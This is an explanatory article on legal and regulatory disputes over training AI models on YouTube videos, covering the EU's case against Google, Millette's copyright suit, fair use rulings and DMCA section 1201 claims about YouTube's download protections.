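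The setting doesn't apply to Google, which is not a third party on its own platform. In June 2025 CNBC reported that Google was training Gemini, its main family of AI models, and Veo 3, its video generator, on YouTube videos. Creators could not opt out, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Videos Are Being Used to Train Google's AI 'Responsibly'*. Thubron's *YouTube creators unaware Google uses their videos to train AI* reports that Google confirmed the training but said it used only a subset of videos and honored its agreements with particular creators.

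"A subset" could still be very large. YouTube has more than 20 billion videos, so 1 per cent would be 200 million, over a thousand times as many as in the captions dataset. The footage also matters for Veo, so by then the issue extended well beyond transcripts.

### The European Commission's investigation

This unequal treatment is now the subject of a competition case. In December 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the European Union's competition law, opened a formal investigation into Google's use of other people's content for AI. Half of the case is about news and other websites whose articles feed the AI answers in Google Search, and the other half is about YouTube.

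The European Commission's *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google* raises concerns that creators can't upload videos to YouTube without letting Google train on them, and that Google doesn't pay creators for this use. YouTube's policies also bar rival AI developers from training on the same videos. If the Commission proves these practices, they may amount to abuse of a dominant position, which EU law prohibits.

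The Commission assumes that creators have granted permission for AI training, which Lottenberg had considered debatable, but objects that they had no real choice. It also slightly overstates the ban on rivals, who may train on a video if its creator has turned on the third-party setting. But rivals need each creator to opt in, while Google starts with permission from all of them. For comparison, Confino reported in 2024 that Google had agreed to pay Reddit $60 million a year for training content, though that money goes to Reddit and not to the people who wrote the posts.

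A remedy for one concern could make the other worse. Letting creators refuse would leave Google with fewer videos but would not help its rivals. Opening YouTube to rivals would help them compete, but it would leave creators with even less control unless the Commission also required their consent.

The case was still open at the end of October 2026. Recent reports cover the half of the case about search. Reuters (2026) reported in *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* that regulators had been asking publishers about an opt-out from AI search features that Google announced in June. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* that five French publishing groups filed a complaint about the same features in late October. The Commission has no legal deadline for a decision and can fine Google up to 10 per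 cent of its annual worldwide revenue.

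## The video creators' lawsuits

Google is not known to have sued OpenAI over the videos, so the legal challenges have come from video creators. They have three possible claims under US law.

| Claim | Who can bring it | What they must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of YouTube's terms | YouTube, as the other party to the contract | OpenAI accepted the terms and broke them | The one-year limit on claims |
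| Copyright infringement | The copyright owner, usually the creator, who must first register a US work | OpenAI copied the work | Fair use |
| Circumvention under section 1201 | Anyone the circumvention injured, even if the work is unregistered | OpenAI bypassed a measure that controls access to the work | Whether YouTube's measures control access |

Creators would struggle to sue under YouTube's agreement with OpenAI, because they would have to persuade a court that it was partly for their benefit. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects the digital locks on copyrighted works. A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If each video counted as one act, a company that took a million videos would owe at least $200 million.

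### Millette's suit over the transcripts

David Millette sued OpenAI in August 2024, alleging that it had transcribed his videos to train its models. He relied only on state law at first and added a copyright claim later, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Davila dismisses, without opposition, Millette's state law claims v. OpenAI, Google*, which describes his cases as among the stranger ones in AI copyright litigation. He may have started with state law because most YouTube videos have no copyright registration, and state-law claims don't require it.

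Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Gets State Claims Cut From YouTubers' Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) lists the state claims as unfair competition and unjust enrichment under California law and deceptive business practices under Massachusetts law. In December 2024 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all three as "squarely preempted by the Copyright Act", meaning that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Without preemption, each state could in effect run its own copyright system, perhaps without fair use.

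A federal judge in California had already dismissed a group of authors' unfair competition claim against OpenAI in July 2024 because it overlapped with their copyright claim, as Akin Gump's *Unfair Competition Claims Dismissed from OpenAI Copyright Case* (2024) explains. A state-law claim fails if it is "qualitatively the same" as a copyright infringement claim.

Millette and his co-plaintiff, Ruslana Petryazhna, did not oppose OpenAI's request. On 24 March 2025, Judge Davila dismissed the three claims with prejudice, so the plaintiffs can't bring them again (Davila, 2025, *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss*). The order is a single page and doesn't discuss preemption. It leaves one claim, direct copyright infringement, which OpenAI had not asked Davila to dismiss.

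The case has since moved to New York. *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos*, a chart from Chat GPT Is Eating the World dated 31 August 2026, lists it in the combined litigation against OpenAI before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. Millette's parallel suits against Google and Nvidia are over. Davila dismissed the state claims against Google too, and Millette later withdrew the rest of that suit. He withdrew the Nvidia suit in March 2025 without prejudice, which leaves him free to sue again.

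### The fair use question in New York

The combined litigation began in April 2025 with a dozen cases, including those of The New York Times and the Authors Guild. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide without a trial whether the training was fair use, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). A judge can grant this kind of ruling, called summary judgment, when the important facts are undisputed. Stein had not ruled by mid-November.

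OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models "learn" from books and articles and do not reproduce them. The publishers answer that the companies copied their work without a licence and used it to build products that compete with it. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works.

Stein has accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. OpenAI quotes 20 briefs that support its position, including one from the US government. The government's support is useful to OpenAI, but Stein doesn't have to agree with the government.

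The dispute before Stein centers on books and news articles, so his ruling may not decide Millette's claim directly, but it would still be the best guide to how he would treat transcripts. OpenAI can't easily deny reproducing the videos' words, since a transcript is meant to be a word-for-word copy. It would have to argue that it made the copy for a new purpose and that a chatbot trained on a video doesn't replace it.

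Two rulings from June 2025 show that a court may also ask how a company got its copies. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use, and so was scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought. But Anthropic had also downloaded millions of books from pirate sites and kept them in a permanent library. Alsup held that this was not fair use, even though Anthropic used some of the same books for training. Anthropic settled with the authors for $1.5 billion.

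Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also found, on the evidence before him, that training on books was fair use. But he considered the downloading together with the training, because Meta had downloaded pirated books to train its models. He left open a claim that Meta had passed books on to others while downloading them through file sharing.

The difference between the two judges' approaches could matter a lot for OpenAI. Under Alsup's, a court could accept training on the transcripts and still hold OpenAI liable for downloading the videos, especially if it kept them afterwards. Under Chhabria's, the legality of the downloading would probably depend on the legality of the training. Neither ruling binds Stein. The comparison with pirated books may also be unfair to OpenAI, because YouTube offers the videos to the public with their creators' consent, while a pirate library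 has no right to its books.

Chhabria also wrote that AI companies would often lose if authors could show that AI-generated works were flooding the market for their own, a theory known as market dilution. The *Kadrey* plaintiffs had little evidence of this. Several briefs before Stein dispute the theory. It might help someone who makes instructional videos, whose viewers can now ask a chatbot how to fix a tap. It is harder to see how a comedian would use it against a model trained on transcripts.

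### Ted Entertainment's suit over video files

The second suit against OpenAI avoids fair use almost entirely. Ted Entertainment, which runs the YouTube channel h3h3 Productions, sued on 3 April 2026 with two makers of golf videos, Matt Fisher and Golfholics. They hope to represent YouTube creators across the United States. Their case is about the video files that OpenAI allegedly took to train Sora and does not directly involve GPT-4's transcripts.

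The creators' only claim is under section 1201. They point out in their *Class Action Complaint* that the claim does not require copyright registration. They also argue that fair use is not a general defense to it, because Congress created specific exemptions instead. If they are right, a company could win on fair use and still owe damages for how it obtained the videos.

The evidence that OpenAI took these particular videos is indirect. OpenAI has disclosed that it trained Sora on "industry-standard machine learning datasets and web crawls", without naming them. The plaintiffs infer that it used four well-known datasets that list YouTube videos. One of them, HD-VILA-100M, lists 146 videos from h3h3 Productions and two from Fisher's channel. The datasets contain links and timestamps but no footage, so a developer has to fetch the videos from YouTube. The plaintiffs believe that OpenAI did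 so with automated download software and changed its IP addresses to avoid blocks.

This is a sensible inference, but OpenAI could have used other datasets.

They identify five measures that YouTube uses to keep people from taking the files:

- a "rolling cipher", a regularly changing code that hides the address of the video file;
- temporary file addresses, each tied to one viewing session;
- tokens showing that a request comes from an approved player;
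- limits and blocks on internet addresses that make too many requests;
- CAPTCHAs, which are tests meant to tell people from software.

According to the plaintiffs, the cipher, temporary addresses and tokens operate every time someone watches a video. YouTube applies the address blocks and CAPTCHAs only when it detects suspicious or heavy traffic.

### Watching a video and taking the file

Whether section 1201 forbids bypassing these measures depends on whether they are access controls, which regulate who can reach a work and how, or copy controls, which only stop people from copying a work they can already reach. The law forbids bypassing only access controls, though it also forbids selling tools designed to bypass copy controls. Nvidia, which the same plaintiffs have sued, says Congress drew this line out of concern for fair use, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *NVIDIA moves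 to dismiss YouTube creator Ted Entertainment's complaint* (2026).

According to its opponents' filing, Ted Entertainment's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2026), OpenAI mainly argues that nothing controls access to the videos because anyone can watch them for free. It reads Section 1201 as protecting access to a "work", meaning the creative work itself, which anyone who can stream a video already has. YouTube's measures, in its view, only make it harder to keep a copy. OpenAI also argues that the plaintiffs have not adequately alleged that the measures were in place when it retrieved the videos.

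The creators reply that permission to stream a video does not include permission to download the file. Ordinary viewers also pass through YouTube's controls, but they don't notice because the player handles them automatically. The creators rely heavily on *Disney v. VidAngel*, a 2017 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind courts in California. VidAngel had used software to decrypt DVDs and copy the films. It argued that the encryption did not control access because anyone with a licensed player could watch the discs, but the court disagreed.

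In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, Saylor (2026), a judge in Massachusetts, gives a careful account of how courts have drawn the line. In the case, record companies accuse Suno, an AI music generator, of copying their recordings from YouTube. Saylor derives three principles from earlier cases.

A measure can control access without keeping everybody out, as the DVD cases show, but not if another route is unprotected. In a case about Lexmark printers, the company's software checked whether a toner cartridge was genuine, but anyone who had bought the printer could read the printer's program directly from memory. The appeals court compared the check to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has no lock. Using the authorised process without permission is not circumvention, so logging in with another person's password does not violate section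 1201.

Suno argued that access to YouTube's videos was open. Saylor answered that this depends on how people stream a video. If YouTube's own player has to get through the rolling cipher to reach the file, access is not open. He added that, on Suno's reasoning, DVD encryption would stop being an access control if studios gave away a player with every disc.

That is a good answer to the point about free viewing, but OpenAI has other arguments. It reportedly says that a sophisticated user can obtain a file's address through an ordinary browser, despite the cipher, and that OpenAI used session credentials in the way YouTube intended. If so, what it did would be closer to using the borrowed password than to using VidAngel's decryption software. Saylor himself wrote that the download tools Suno used might work through authorised means, bypass the cipher altogether, or fall in between. He could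 not tell which without evidence about how they work.

According to the plaintiffs' brief, OpenAI also says that it never encountered a CAPTCHA while retrieving their works. This apparent admission is weak evidence that OpenAI retrieved the works, because the account comes from OpenAI's opponents and a defendant at this stage usually argues as if the allegations were true.

### How judges have ruled

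Judges have so far mostly let claims about YouTube go ahead. In April, Hellerstein (2026), a federal judge in New York, refused to dismiss record companies' claim that Udio, another music generator, had bypassed the rolling cipher. On 18 August, Saylor ruled on whether the record companies could add a section 1201 claim to their suit against Suno, but he used the same test as for a motion to dismiss.

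The next day Judge André Birotte in California ruled that Snap must face a suit from Ted Entertainment and other creators, MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026) reported. The suit is the closest match to the OpenAI case, with the same five measures and much the same allegations. Birotte found it plausible that all five control access. He called them "modest" but "barriers nonetheless", in a passage that the creators quote against OpenAI.

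Three more companies lost similar motions in the autumn:

- **ByteDance.** In early October Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley let the suit against TikTok's owner proceed, according to MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026). Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* reports that she found it plausible that the company had circumvented "at least some" of the measures.
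- **Apple.** Judge Richard Seeborg ruled against it a week later, as MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026) reported.
- **Runway.** A New York judge refused to dismiss a suit against this maker of AI video tools, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*.

Corley and Seeborg sit in the same federal district as Judge Beth Labson Freeman, who is hearing the OpenAI case. She isn't bound by their rulings or by Birotte's, but she would need a reason to rule differently.

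None of these decisions establishes that a company broke the law. On a motion to dismiss, the judge must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, "even if doubtful in fact", and asks only whether they would support a plausible claim. The string of wins therefore gives considerable support to the legal theory but is very little evidence of what OpenAI did.

Outside YouTube, the results are more mixed. In July 2026, a judge dismissed Google's section 1201 suit against SerpApi, a company that scrapes Google's search results, but allowed Google to try again (Masnick and Dark Helmet, *dmca 1201*, a collection of Techdirt blog posts). Days later, a New York judge let most of Reddit's claims against SerpApi proceed. He accepted that CAPTCHAs and bot-detection systems can control access even when people can read the same material freely (Loeb & Loeb, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*,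 2026).

OpenAI has won one ruling on section 1201. Ziff Davis, which publishes websites such as PCMag, alleged that OpenAI had ignored the instructions in the publisher's robots.txt files. Stein dismissed that claim in his *Opinion and Order* (2025) of 15 December. Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*, quotes his reasoning that such instructions are "merely requests", which a crawler can ignore without a key or special process.

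The ruling weakens one point Google's spokesman made in 2024, when he cited YouTube's robots.txt in response to the reports about OpenAI. Ignoring that file would not by itself violate section 1201, at least in Stein's view, though it could still matter under YouTube's terms. The ruling doesn't help OpenAI much against Ted Entertainment, whose claim is about measures that go beyond requesting that crawlers stay away.

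An appeals court may soon rule in a case about YouTube itself. Yout, a website that lets people save YouTube videos, sued the Recording Industry Association of America in 2020 to establish that its service was legal. It lost in 2022 and appealed to the Second Circuit, which covers New York. The appeal still appears to be undecided. *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers* (Van der Sar, 2025) describes the same disagreement. Yout says that anybody with a browser can reach the videos, and the association says that Yout is confusing a right to watch with a right to download. Hellerstein invited the parties in the Udio case to tell him when the Second Circuit rules, according to *Judge Hellerstein denies Udio's motion to dismiss DMCA anti-circumvention claim* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026). A ruling would bind Stein and Hellerstein but not Freeman.

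Neither suit against OpenAI includes a section 1201 claim over GPT-4's transcripts. The theory would extend to them fairly easily, since Whisper needs a video's audio, which YouTube's measures also protect. The deadline is a bigger problem, because plaintiffs generally have three years to sue and OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. Many courts count the three years from when the plaintiff discovered the violation or should have, so creators might have until April 2027 if a court counted from the Times article. They would also have to show which measures YouTube was using in 2022 or earlier.

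Freeman is due to hear OpenAI's motion to dismiss on 17 December 2026. If she denies it, the creators can start demanding evidence. The record companies suing Suno used this process to ask in writing where it got its recordings, and in May 2025 Suno answered that it had downloaded them from YouTube.
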